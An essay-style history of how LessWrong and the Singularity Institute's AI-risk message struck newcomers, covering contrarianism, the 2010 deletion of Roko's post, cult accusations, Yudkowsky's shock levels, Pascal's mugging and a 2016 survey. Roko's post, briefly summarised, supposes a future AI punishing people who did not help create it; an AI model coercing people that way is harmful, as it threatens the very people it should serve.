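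*Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* replied to a critic who had grouped Yudkowsky's views together in this way. Scott Alexander listed four charges: that Yudkowsky considered many-worlds an open-and-shut case, thought philosophers were morons for not having settled easy problems, was certain that cryonics would work, and believed dietary science had killed millions. The last is accurate, since Yudkowsky does make that claim about dietary scientists in *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*. The charge about cryonics doesn't fit the same post, where he refused to call it a slam-dunk. Readers who group several strange opinions together are less likely to notice how firmly the author holds each one.

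Yudkowsky's manner didn't always help. One LessWrong user kept wondering when somebody would quote his remark that parents who don't sign their children up for cryonics are lousy parents. The user favored signing children up, but thought that whether parents did so was very weak evidence of how well they otherwise treated their children.

The assumption of atheism put off fewer people than it might have, since readers can evidently set aside a site's opinions when they want something else from it. In 2011 a commenter doubted that anyone who couldn't cope with the assumption would cope with the rest of the site. Another user replied that they had done so for a while. They had arrived as a liberal believer interested in the practical advice, hadn't worried much about the religious parts, and had later lost their faith.

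Yudkowsky had described the underlying problem in a post shortly before *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*. He argued that the first people to support a strange but correct idea are those who care least about fitting in, and that they tend to hold other strange ideas and state them bluntly. The idea then becomes associated with them, and more conventional people avoid it. He was thinking of a recorded conversation with Scott Aaronson, who said he was less uncomfortable with many-worlds than with the air of satisfaction that often came with it.

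One commenter advised contrarians to seem normal in every other respect. Yudkowsky said he couldn't do that if he tried for a hundred years, but he did not disagree with the advice. Another commenter doubted that smug contrarians had earned their smugness, since most hold many unusual beliefs and are probably wrong about too many of them.

### The pleasure of disagreeing

Yvain, later known as Scott Alexander, gave a less flattering explanation of why clever people hold unpopular opinions. In *Intellectual Hipsters and Meta-Contrarianism* (2010), he considered questions where one side has an obvious argument and the other a subtle one. Anyone can see that death is bad, but it takes some ingenuity to see that it has a few benefits, such as making room for a new generation. So people can show off their intelligence by dwelling on the benefits, even if the obvious side is right.

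Very clever people may then want to distinguish themselves from the merely clever. Yvain compared them to families with old money, who avoid flashy jewelry so that nobody mistakes them for the newly rich. These "meta-contrarians" reject the subtle argument and often end up with a conclusion like the naive one. Yvain thought this had brought LessWrong users back to the truth about death but could mislead people about global warming. He suspected that global warming doubters were more common in LessWrong's social circle than among college professors.

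One of his examples was aid to Africa. Some people don't care about it, others want to give it, and a third group argues against giving it. A newcomer who meets someone from the third group can't tell from the conclusion alone whether that person has thought hard about development economics or just doesn't care. On LessWrong, someone who argued against aid might expect to seem sophisticated and be surprised when a visitor thought them heartless.

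Yvain told readers who held these opinions to be extra suspicious of a wish to contradict the prevailing contrarian view, especially if they enjoyed doing so. He did not tell them to abandon the opinions, since that would only repeat the contrarian habit. A later post, *Narcissistic Contrarianism*, criticized people who "make an art form" of combining exotic beliefs. LessWrong users had identified the habit and warned each other about it, although a visitor reading an ordinary comment thread would not necessarily see the warnings.

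### A deleted post

Quarrels over moderation could make a newcomer doubt the community's judgment much faster than any list of its opinions would. In 2006, the SL4 mailing list expelled a member after a heated argument, but few people who found LessWrong several years later would have heard of it.

A second, much more public quarrel began in July 2010, when Roko, a popular LessWrong writer, posted an argument that a future AI might punish people who had known about it but had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post, and moderators kept removing parts of the discussion. Roko left the forum. Some users defended the deletion, saying that spreading the idea could do harm, and one said that some people had found the discussion very distressing.

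In his 2009 post on downvoting, Yudkowsky explained why he usually sided with moderators. He had often run the server himself, and had seen discussion groups decay because their moderators doubted themselves too much. He thought a community with seriously abusive moderators was probably not worth saving, but that moderators were accused of abuse more often than they were guilty of it. One reader with more experience of bad moderators disagreed. That reader had seen enough forums die from bad moderation to look carefully before signing up anywhere.

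The newcomer who commented on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* a few weeks after the deletion had seen the quarrel as an outsider. They had read much of the Sequences and used LessWrong mainly to talk to "exceptionally smart people". The newcomer said that Roko had left because of abuse, and was surprised that almost nobody on the site seemed to realize how bad it looked. Anyone who knew LessWrong only from this episode, they wrote, would be irrational not to suspect "some loony cult thing". The newcomer had wondered whether to be associated with the site at all, even as an occasional commenter. They also thought Roko's departure was a loss in itself, because he was one of the few members who wrote well for outsiders.

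A longer-standing reader agreed, and kept coming back only because they already knew that most people on the site were sane. Even so, the affair had made them think the institute was significantly less likely to succeed, and had forced them to consider whether Yudkowsky had gone mad. Another member just thought the affair was confusing and made no sense.

These reactions differ partly because the readers had different amounts of earlier evidence. Suppose a regular is 95% confident that the moderators are sensible, and a newcomer is 50% confident. Suppose also that sensible moderators would delete a post like this one 5% of the time, and foolish moderators 50% of the time. After the deletion, their confidence that the moderators are sensible should be:

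- Regular: 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 66%
- Newcomer: 0.5 × 0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 9%

The numbers are invented, but they show how both people could reason correctly and reach opposite conclusions. The regular still thinks there was probably a good reason, while the newcomer thinks there probably wasn't.

LessWrong users had a similar debate about the deletion. One argued that people who trusted Yudkowsky's judgment should think it more likely that the idea was dangerous. A critic replied that outsiders had no such trust and that many cranks were competing for their attention and money, so they needed an explanation they could check step by step. The first user doubted that this was possible, because anyone with enough background to follow the explanation would no longer be an outsider. Yudkowsky had given XiXiDu much the same answer about the case for AI risk.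 The answer was weaker as a reply to a complaint about censorship, because the moderators were also removing the material readers needed to judge the idea.

It is unclear how many people the episode put off at the time. One user, commenting on the same post about public relations, thought that hardly anyone at that summer's Singularity Summit would have heard of it unless they already read LessWrong, and doubted that anyone would publish an account. This was probably right about the summer of 2010 but wrong about later years. Critics pointed out that trying to suppress the idea had made it much better known, and in 2014 the online magazine Slate ran an article about it. By then, some people first heard of LessWrong as the site whose founder had banned a frightening idea about AI.

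### Scoring LessWrong as a cult

The newcomer's remark about a cult started an argument about whether LessWrong was one. A defender argued that cryonics and the movements around advanced technology matched none of seven published cult checklists on Wikipedia, even though the lists came from opponents of cults, who had good reason to make their criteria broad. A critic then scored LessWrong itself on two of the lists, the first by Eileen Barker, a sociologist who studies new religious movements.

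| Barker's warning sign | The critic's score for LessWrong |
|---|---|
| Members cut themselves off from society | Hard to argue, apart from some social separation |
| Members depend on the group for their view of reality | Yes, many trusted Yudkowsky's conclusions without understanding the arguments |
| Other people make members' important decisions | Yes, some had signed up for cryonics on his advice |
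| Sharp divisions between "us" and "them" that nobody may question | Yes, for example over religion |
| Leaders claim divine authority | No |
| The group is single-mindedly focused on a goal | Yes |

The critic therefore thought LessWrong was probably a cult by Barker's list. The defender thought two to four of the six signs applied, and only the last applied strongly. The defender believed that most people who posted on the site had not signed up for cryonics, and that those who argued against it got good karma scores. Members rejected religion but still valued the work of Robert Aumann, a religious mathematician.

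The second list was by Shirley Harrison. The critic again thought LessWrong fit the description of a cult, because Yudkowsky believed he had a special mission, people used the Sequences to end arguments, and members thought they were right and everyone else was wrong. The defender accepted that between two and six of Harrison's items applied, none of them strongly, and concluded that LessWrong was "probably not a cult".

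They also argued about Yudkowsky's pay. The defender offered to give $50 to charity if it was far above the average for researchers at similar nonprofits. Someone looked up the figure, which was public, and found that he had earned $88,610 in 2008, in a town where the median income was about $69,000. This didn't settle the bet, which compared him with other researchers.

The two sides of the debate over whether the forum was a cult disagreed mainly about how much each sign of a cult had to apply before it counted. Some signs apply widely, since a hospital charity is also focused on a goal and most people rely on others for their views on subjects they don't understand. "Cult" was a poor description of the forum because members could read outside criticism, argue with the founder and leave whenever they liked. But a newcomer who wanted to discuss AI first had to get past this debate, and might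 reasonably have wondered why it was necessary.

Later attempts to deal with the accusation that LessWrong was a cult sometimes drew more attention to it. In April 2012, a user replaced the word "cult" with "phyg", made by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that search engines would not connect the word with LessWrong. Several commenters thought disguising the word made a site look more like a cult than using it did. The LessWrong Wiki entry *Phyg* joked that the forum "may or may not be" one. In *open thread october 27 31 2013* (2013), a member asked how much to change their mind each time a new visitor accused the forum of "messianic groupthink", and whether they would burn in hell for asking. Someone replied with a homemade checklist that included donating aggressively to MIRI and going to meetups.

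### The case for keeping people out

The user who wrote "phyg" was complaining that LessWrong was not exclusive enough. The user said it had the best ratio of good discussion to noise of any site they knew, and that most of the noise came from people who had not read the relevant posts. They also said members reliably voted down mistakes about the basics but tolerated bad comments about ethics and AI.

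Yudkowsky had given the general argument in his 2009 post, where he compared a good discussion group to a garden and argued that tolerating fools can ruin it. In his account, a fool joins and the conversation gets slightly worse. Existing members stay out of loyalty, but the group is now less attractive to the kind of people it wants. A second fool arrives and starts talking to the first. Then some of the members with the highest standards leave, because they have the best alternatives.

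The member who said in 2011 that the reading requirement discouraged some contributors, and that this was a feature, also listed the people it might keep out: cranks, people who express themselves badly, and people too lazy to question their own ideas. In another discussion, a user compared the forum to a book group, which can welcome people who haven't read the book without summarizing it for them every week.

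Other users disliked the idea of more exclusivity. A lawyer interested in cognitive biases but not AI took the 2012 post to mean "people like me should not be here". Its author replied that such people were welcome as long as they didn't write ignorant posts about AI or philosophy. Someone who had lurked for over a year and read only a handful of the Sequences wrote, "I am noise and I am part of the doom of your community." Another regular hoped that newcomers would not see the discussion.

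A filter of this kind can succeed by its members' standards and still lose most of the people they want. Suppose 1,000 people visit a forum, and 50 of them would become good contributors. The forum's demands and manners let through 30% of those 50, but only 5% of everyone else.

| | Would contribute well | Would not | Share who would contribute well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All visitors | 50 | 950 | 5% |
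| Those who stay | 15 | About 48 | 24% |
| Those who leave | 35 | About 902 | 4% |

The numbers are again invented. The filter has lost 35 of the 50 good contributors, but it would look excellent to members of this forum, who would see that nearly a quarter of the people who joined were good and that only about one in 25 of those who left would have been.

Losing 35 of the 50 good contributors might still be worthwhile if Yudkowsky's story about the garden is right. If all 1,000 visitors stayed and their noise soon drove out more than 35 of the 50, the forum would have fewer good contributors than with the filter. But apart from any effect on the quality of discussion, the AI risk community lost a possible recruit whenever someone capable left and, by multifoliaterose's reasoning, might have gained a critic.

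### What the filter selected for

Downvoting could also select newcomers for confidence rather than ability. One LessWrong user recalled that their biggest obstacle to saying hello had been "a tremendous fear of being downvoted". That fear nearly kept them out, yet they went on to earn over 1,000 karma, which made them a valuable member by the forum's own measure. The same fear presumably did keep out others who were just as able but slightly more anxious.

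An even smaller obstacle had deterred people from writing for Overcoming Bias. The blog accepted posts from anyone who emailed them to a moderator, but very few people did. When LessWrong let users publish directly, several dozen soon did so. In *Beware Trivial Inconveniences*, Yvain admitted that he had been one of those who held back, both because of the trouble involved and because he felt that sending in a post would be an arrogant claim to be the equal of Hanson and Yudkowsky. The email requirement had stopped a writer who became one of the forum's favorites, though it would not have stopped a confident crank.

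Downvotes could also select for agreement. Yudkowsky's advice that voters not worry too much about their motives would produce good results if they were right nine times out of ten, but nobody had checked, and voters who simply disliked a conclusion would be the least likely to notice if they were wrong. In reply to the 2012 post, one user wanted members to read the Sequences "and even agree with them in a horrifying manner", perhaps only half seriously. In another user's parody of a famous poem about persecution, the forum drives out first the professional philosophers, then the statisticians of a rival school, then the people sceptical about AI, until nobody is left to talk to. A third user said that LessWrong's members responded politely to intelligent criticism but rarely changed their views because of it. According to LessWrong's *Contrarianism*, longtime member Wei Dai published a post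 four days after the 2012 one, asking how the forum could get "more and better" contrarians of its own.

These examples come from people who stayed, so they can't show how often each trait determined whether someone stayed or left. They do suggest that the community selected for people with spare time, thick skins, a taste for argument and some sympathy with the forum's assumptions. Such people can be very good at finding mistakes in an argument about AI. But these traits don't make someone right, and selecting for them would not have helped the institute find experienced researchers, managers or people who could explain its work to the public.

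One commenter on the 2012 post thought LessWrong was trying both to attract new people and to hold advanced discussions without them, and that these goals conflicted. The newcomer of 2010 had made a similar point, that a closed circle could assume whatever knowledge and attitudes it liked, but a large public website had to consider how it looked to everyone else. Another user suggested raising the standard by making posts more technical, as mathematics blogs do. Readers who can't follow a proof usually stop reading without feeling insulted, and those who can follow it are welcome to comment regardless of their views on cryonics.

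## Apocalyptic stakes and tone

Newcomers also had to decide what to make of the community's message that everyone might die unless a few people solved a hard problem in time. Yudkowsky had expected this to frighten people. Before the Singularity Institute existed, he devised the scale that SL4 was named after, to predict which ideas would be too much for which listeners.

### A scale of shock

In *Future Shock Levels*, a short web page from 1999, Yudkowsky sorted people by the technologies they could think about calmly.

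| Level | What a person takes in stride | Typical people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The technology of everyday life | Most people, including journalists and politicians |
| 1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred | Programmers and early adopters |
| 2 | Medical immortality, travel between planets, major genetic engineering | The average science fiction fan |
| 3 | Nanotechnology, human-level AI, copying minds into computers | Transhumanists, who want technology to transform human beings |
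| 4 | The Singularity and the end of life as people know it | Singularitarians and hardly anyone else |

He thought an idea one level above the listener's own causes enthusiasm, while one two levels above causes a strong reaction, which could be delight or disbelief. Three levels, he thought, frighten people, and a speaker who tries four might be burned at the stake. By this reckoning, telling a journalist about the intelligence explosion meant making the largest jump on the scale.

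The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, recommended the scale on its website. According to its notice, readers have probably found their own level if the lower ones seem boring and the higher ones "look flaky". The institute also suggested rewording the ideas at Level 4 to make them easier on newcomers.

People soon used the levels as a mark of sophistication. In *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2000) complained that nearly everyone used the levels to describe what fascinated people, when he had meant them to measure what no longer shocked people. He put New Age believers at about minus three because pyramids could still impress them.

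The scale also made it easy to mistake disagreement for fright. A physicist might listen calmly to a Level 4 idea and still think it was wrong. In a LessWrong discussion, *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a former Singularitarian made the same distinction, saying they could talk comfortably about any scenario, however wild, without believing it would happen. When someone suggested that higher levels were more correct, the former Singularitarian replied that the people who thought so were the ones at the higher levels.

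### A plan to avoid frightening people

Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, applied the scale to recruitment. He wanted to create a smarter-than-human AI by 2010, preferably by 2005. At this stage he saw nanotechnology as the danger, because he expected it to produce weapons that could sterilize the Earth. He thought AI would save humanity, but somebody had to build a superhuman one first. Within a few years he came to see AI itself as the main danger, but he still warned, in much the same way, that humanity faced either total ruin or an enormous prize and had little time.

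He wrote that sudden exposure to all of the group's ideas would probably send some readers "screaming into the night, maybe literally". He proposed introducing the ideas in stages. Magazine articles and introductory pages would leave out the most startling parts, a second set of pages would go further, and the full account would be for people who kept following the links. He insisted that writers must not lie at any stage, though they could be vague about, for example, how superhuman minds would help humanity. A writer who expected an AI to rebuild the solar system molecule by molecule could not instead describe a few enhanced humans making scientific discoveries, because a reader who reached the full account would feel deceived.

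The plan was thoughtful but hard to carry out on the web. A visitor could arrive at the most advanced page first, and a reporter could quote its last paragraph without the argument before it, which Yudkowsky said had already happened to him. He also admitted that he had not yet rewritten his own sites to follow the plan.

He also didn't expect to win over many readers. He assumed it would take at least 1,000 of them to produce one helpful recruit, or perhaps 100 if they were already comfortable with Level 2 or 3. By that estimate, even a successful text would leave nearly everyone unmoved, so he could easily have overlooked the additional readers lost because of its tone.

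The plan recommended careful introductions, but its own language was much less restrained. Yudkowsky hoped the institute would become "the Silicon Crusade", and wanted readers to feel the "holiness of creating a new mind unmarred by hate". He wrote that working towards the Singularity was a real job, unlike an "over-and-above hobby" such as trying to end war or world hunger. *The Singularitarian Principles*, another of his early texts, defined a Singularitarian as a "friend, advocate, defender, and agent" of the Singularity, although it also accepted people who were merely curious and not fanatical.

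Yudkowsky was about 20 when he wrote the plan, and it soon had a note at the top saying that much of it was obsolete. Few people who discovered LessWrong in 2010 would have started with it. But they could still come across his remark about the meteorite, in which he talked of seeing the planet through to safety.

### The likeness to religion

Many outsiders could compare a story like this to the Rapture, when some evangelical Christians believe God will lift believers to heaven before the final disasters. A character in a 1998 novel by the Scottish science fiction writer Ken MacLeod described the Singularity as the Rapture for nerds, and the joke caught on.

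The novelist Charles Stross had written so much fiction about the Singularity that some readers assumed he believed in it. He responded in a June 2011 essay, *Three arguments against the singularity*. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity*, he said people periodically emailed him assuming he was a "fire-breathing extropian zealot" waiting for "the rapture of the nerds". He wrote that it was time to set the record straight and added that Santa Claus doesn't exist.

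He argued that people would choose to build machines that sensed human needs and treated them as their own, with no separate self to compete. Such a machine might harm its owner by accident, he thought, but it was no more likely to do so deliberately than people are to shoot themselves in the head. He thought it just as unlikely to make itself more intelligent and acquire new motives. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) quoted his forecast that there would be no sudden or gradual take-off, only "increasingly solicitous machines". A supporter of the institute could dispute this by asking whether developers would stop at such machines. The jokes about the Rapture and Santa Claus were harder to answer because they contained no premise to dispute.

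Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his early work on digital money, was closer to the movement. In 2011 he wrote on his blog that several of his friends had become caught up in it. He agreed that computers help people design better computers, but he rejected "the Singularity" with a capital S, which he considered basically a religious idea and a good way to sell AI research to investors who like long odds.

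Szabo also objected on technical grounds, arguing that growth that looks exponential eventually levels off as it meets physical limits. Machines had taken over human skills one at a time, beginning with arithmetic, and he expected specialized machines to beat a general one in the marketplace. His friends had heard the same message and reacted very differently, so the religious flavour evidently did not repel everyone in his circle. It is impossible to tell from his post whether it repelled him or just gave him a name for an idea he already thought was wrong. In the comments, people on both sides soon compared each other to religious believers.

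Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, had already argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular books on robotics and AI repeat the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses. They describe a flawed present, a new world to come and a purified body to live in, which in these books is a computer. His main examples were the roboticist Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, both optimists. The pattern fits the institute less well, because its researchers expected a bad outcome by default for everyone, including believers.

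James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, wrote about millennial thinking in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection that also has a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI. Hughes warned that people who expect a total transformation of the world are prone to errors such as fatalism, excessive hope and an inflated idea of their own group's role. But he argued that the same feelings can push slow institutions to act against a real danger, and he did not conclude that such people should be ignored.

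The comparison does give a newcomer some evidence. People have predicted the end of the world many times, often with a date and a small group who understood what was coming, and so far they have all been wrong, so it is sensible to start out doubtful of the next such group. The record is a little less damning than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. Like the forum's manners, it also has no bearing on whether a self-improving machine would keep its goals. Horgan introduced his interview with Yudkowsky by mentioning him alongside Francis Collins, a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. The pairing shows how strange Yudkowsky's belief seemed to Horgan, but not which of the two men had the better reasons.

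### Tiny chances of saving everyone

People who took the argument more seriously could still distrust what it implied about their money. The usual way to compare uncertain projects is by expected value, which multiplies each result by its probability. With seven billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of saving them all is worth 7,000 lives:

7,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 7,000

If a donation of $1 million bought that chance, it would save a life for every $143, which very few charities could match. But if the true chance was one in a billion, the same donation would be worth seven lives at about $143,000 each. The case for donating depended on which probability was right, but nobody could tell from the institute's work in 2010.

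The sums become even larger when they include people not yet born. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom assumed that the Earth could support at least 10^16 future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. On these assumptions, almost any donation or other sacrifice looks justified, which is a good reason to suspect a flaw in the reasoning.

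Yudkowsky had pointed out the problem himself in a 2007 post. He named it "Pascal's mugging", after the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it worth believing in God. In Yudkowsky's version, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people unless he gets it. The victim thinks this is almost certainly a lie, but the stranger can always name a bigger number, and adding a few symbols can increase the number far more than it increases the victim's disbelief. Under simple expected-value reasoning, the victim should then pay. Yudkowsky thought that paying was obviously wrong, and presented the case as an unsolved problem for anyone designing an AI that reasons this way.

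Szabo applied the idea to the movement in 2012, as LessWrong users discussed in *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal's Scams*. He said that, by naive reasoning, a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $1 billion is worth nearly $1 million of effort. That works for a lottery with known odds, but he argued that in real life people usually assign a low probability because they have very little evidence, so the figure is little more than a guess. He confirmed in the comments on his blog that he meant Singularitarians.

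One LessWrong user called this "a terrible misrepresentation". The user said that the institute did not ask for donations on such grounds, and that Yudkowsky and other staff had explicitly rejected them, arguing that the risks were quite probable. Someone replied that if so, the institute had a serious public relations problem. Another participant objected that the institute's work also had to be likely to avert the danger.

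Both sides could be right, because they were talking about different probabilities. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI will destroy humanity by default, a 1% chance that the institute's work would prevent this, and a donor who supplies a thousandth of what the work costs. The donor's share of the effect is:

0.2 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000002

In this invented example, the danger has about a one-in-six chance of occurring, but the donor has only a two-in-a-million chance of making the difference. That small chance alone doesn't make the donation a case of Pascal's mugging. A voter in a large election also has a tiny chance of deciding the result, and people don't usually consider a party's request for their vote a Pascal's mugging. An outsider could reasonably doubt the 1% figure, since the institute had little evidence for it yet.

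The thread is poor evidence of how many people shared these doubts. Much of the criticism came from a few persistent accounts. One user noticed that two of them wrote "Ghmm", which nobody else on the site did, and concluded that at least those two probably belonged to the same person.

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell offered a more general answer in 2011, in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. He treated an estimate of a charity's value as a noisy measurement, which people should combine with what they already know about charities. Suppose that the values of charities follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that someone estimates one charity's value at X. If the error in the estimate also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation s, the best guess is:

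X ÷ (1 + s²)

An estimate of 10 comes down to 5 if its error is 1, but to about 0.1 if its error is 10. If the error keeps growing in proportion to the claim, an estimate of 100 comes down to 0.01, so the charity that promises more looks worse. This result depends on the bell curves, which make extreme successes very rare. If a few projects achieve thousands of times more than the rest, the formula discounts them too heavily. Still, it gives a precise reason why a careful donor might become less interested as the claims grew.

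### How the warning sounded to AI researchers

The warning was more personal for people who worked on AI, because it implied that they might be the ones to kill everybody. Ben Goertzel's 2010 essay on the "Scary Idea" is the best account of how this felt. The institute had helped to fund his open-source project, OpenCog, in 2008, and for a while he held the title of director of research at the institute.

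After Goertzel described his current work on his blog, many readers commented that they hoped it would fail before it killed everyone. In the text that IEET published, he quoted one who told him that if he went ahead without being 100% sure it was safe, "you're committing the Holocaust". Goertzel thought this person probably had no direct connection with the Singularity Institute, but said many others had written similar things, some of them privately. He suggested that he might take the opposite view, that people who held back a beneficial AI because of speculative fears were killing his grandmother.

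He wrote that he had radical ideas himself, but that they did not involve telling whole fields of research that their success would kill everybody. If he accepted the Scary Idea, he would have to stop building advanced AI and even stop publishing theories about how to do it, which few researchers would welcome.

Most of the essay, however, is about the argument. Goertzel found it fairly plausible that a mind chosen at random would not care about people. But he thought human values were robust, since they had changed many times, and that a sudden leap in ability was unlikely before a machine had clearly reached the level of a very intelligent human. He doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe, partly because nobody knew how to turn "safety" into a precise mathematical goal. He wanted researchers to build simple systems, such as artificial toddlers, and learn about their ethics by experiment.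 The institute's supporters feared that one of those systems might make a sudden leap in ability.

Goertzel's relations with the institute survived the quarrel. In January 2012, Luke Muehlhauser opened a written debate with him, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, by listing things they agreed on, including that humanity was on a risky course. Goertzel returned to the subject in *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015), a long journal article on Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's books. The hostile comments had annoyed him but had not driven him away from the question. However, he had known the people involved for years, and a stranger might have been less patient.

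Established researchers were also unconvinced. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term effects of their work. Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that there was "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. They observed that predictions of utopia and catastrophe both frighten people because both involve radical change. The group that had studied these concerns suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

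The interim report did not itself give those reasons, so a newcomer who read it could learn what the experts thought but not how good their case was. The panel was not entirely dismissive, however. Its members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study how likely it was.

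Tone had something to do with the panel's reaction. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside the field and had seemed "too alarmist". He reported that five years on, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. He credited this mainly to progress in machine perception, as computers were finally beginning to see and hear, and his slides don't mention any improvement in how people expressed the warnings. This suggests that the lack of visible progress had mattered more than the alarmist tone.

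A calmer messenger was not necessarily more persuasive at the time. In January 2013, Huw Price, a philosophy professor at Cambridge, wrote in *The New York Times* that the possible dangers deserved study even if the Singularity was unlikely. Dechter (2013) replied the same day in *Is AI scary?* that, having toiled for months on an AI algorithm, he was "not remotely worried".

### Could the warning have been milder?

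The institute's defenders could reply that an alarming claim is bound to sound alarming, and that someone who believes a technology will probably kill everyone but describes it as a matter for further study is misleading people. Yudkowsky had said in his plan that there was no use pretending to find his own subject unbelievable. He argued that sympathetic readers would not take it seriously unless he did, and that hostile readers would see through the pretense and be horrified anyway.

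This is a good defence of saying that people might die, but not of everything newcomers objected to. I. J. Good began his 1965 article by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he wrote it in the ordinary prose of a scientific paper. Chalmers discussed disaster in the same even tone as the rest of his numbered argument. Neither wrote of a crusade or made a comparison with the Holocaust. A writer could therefore have removed some of the shock, though probably not most of it, without changing the claim.

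### Experiments on dire messages

In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed that dire warnings about climate change can fail because they threaten people's belief that the world is fair, and some people protect this belief by doubting the warning. In their first experiment, 97 students read an article about global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Among students who strongly believed that the world is fair, those who read the dire ending became more sceptical about global warming, and those who read the hopeful one became less sceptical.

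In the second experiment, 45 people unscrambled sentences that suggested either a just or an unjust world, and then all watched alarming videos about climate change. Those who had unscrambled the "just world" sentences ended up more sceptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions. Both samples were small, and the effect depended on what people believed beforehand, so the result doesn't mean that frightening messages generally backfire.

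In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples, with over 27,000 people in total, and found that frightening messages on average moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour modestly in the intended direction. The messages worked better when they included advice on what to do about the danger. Most of them concerned health, where the advice might be to stop smoking or have a test. A LessWrong reader who accepted the warning about AI could give money to the institute or try to become a mathematician. These options didn't suit most people, and the institute might have kept more of them by offering something easier to do.

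In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, and did not make them less concerned about present harms such as bias. So warnings of catastrophe don't simply repel the general public. But the experiment didn't compare calm warnings with apocalyptic ones, or test whether people wanted to associate with those who gave them. The machine-learning researchers in the 2022 pilot study, who disliked an emphasis on fear, were more like the readers the institute most wanted to recruit.

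### Why the polls of 2026 don't settle it

By 2026 the fear that future AI could threaten human survival had become common. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73% of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned about it, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). The early warnings may still have been too alarming for newcomers.

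But the people who answered that poll had lived with capable AI for several years, and many used it themselves. They had heard the warning from well-known scientists and the heads of AI companies. Someone in 2008 would have read it on a blog, when computers could barely recognize a cat in a photograph. On Yudkowsky's scale, an idea that was four levels above most people in 1999 was perhaps one level above them by 2026, or none, so it would predict a different reaction to the same words.

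The poll also measured concern about the danger, not opinions of the people who first warned of it. A respondent who was very worried about AI could still have stopped reading in 2008 at the word "crusade".

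## How many were put off, and whether they came back

Nobody counted the people who read a page about the Singularity in 2008 and read no further. The best available count comes from a 2016 survey in which a LessWrong user called ingres asked the site's current and former readers what had been wrong with it. Two prominent outsiders, Holden Karnofsky and Scott Aaronson, also kept their distance for years and later explained why.

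### The 2016 survey

By 2016 many of LessWrong's users had scattered to personal blogs, Tumblr and Facebook, which they called the diaspora. The 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey was meant for them as well as for people still on the forum. It began as market research for a website that ingres was building for the same readers. It drew 3,083 responses between 24 March and 1 May, more than twice as many as the 2014 survey. That total includes people who answered only some of the questions, according to *HOWTO*, a later post about running the surveys.

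Respondents could describe in their own words what had been wrong with LessWrong's philosophy and its community "at its peak". ingres then sorted the answers by hand. These were the most common:

| Philosophy | Answers | Community | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scholarship | 20 | Unwelcoming | 12 |
| Arrogance | 16 | Too much theory | 12 |
| Too much theory | 14 | Groupthink | 11 |
| Lack of rigor | 14 | Not enough community infrastructure | 10 |
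| Misfocused | 13 | Too contrarian | 10 |
| Nothing | 13 | Insufficiently indexed | 9 |
| Reinventing existing work | 10 | Cultish | 9 |
| Personality cult | 10 | | |

Few respondents made these familiar complaints. The 20 answers about narrow scholarship amount to about 0.6% of respondents, and the 12 about an unwelcoming community to 0.4%. The seven complaints about philosophy total 97 answers, so at most 97 people, or about 3%, made them. Nearly as many people wrote that nothing had been wrong as wrote that the site was arrogant.

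Most respondents probably left these boxes empty, but they may still have had complaints. Some had never seen the site at its peak. One person who complained about it said this, and 241 people had found LessWrong through Slate Star Codex, a blog that Scott Alexander started only in 2013. People also complain more readily when they can choose from a list. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey*, 252 of the 1,766 people who answered another question, or 14%, counted cryonics among their major frustrations with the site. That is more than twelve times as many people as wrote about narrow scholarship, but the real difference in how many people each bothered was probably smaller.

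The sorting was also rough. ingres warned that laziness and personal political bias could have affected it, and that some answers didn't quite fit their categories. One reader noticed that a respondent who found Roko's argument about a punishing AI "mildly off-putting" had been counted among those who wanted more discussion of it. ingres had swapped that answer with another, so the totals were still right. A difference of two or three answers between categories therefore means little. ingres also admitted that leaving out a question about what had been good was an oversight that made the picture one-sided.

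### No typical complainant

Another reader downloaded the data to look for an "average complainant". This reader admitted being reluctant to listen to people who "never really got it", and wanted to know whether such a group existed.

Almost every complaint came from people who varied widely, including in how much of the site they had read. The complaints appeared to be only weakly related, so someone who disliked the software, for example, was not much more likely to think the standards were too high. The reader ran no formal statistical tests and described the result as "just a bunch of people with different opinions".

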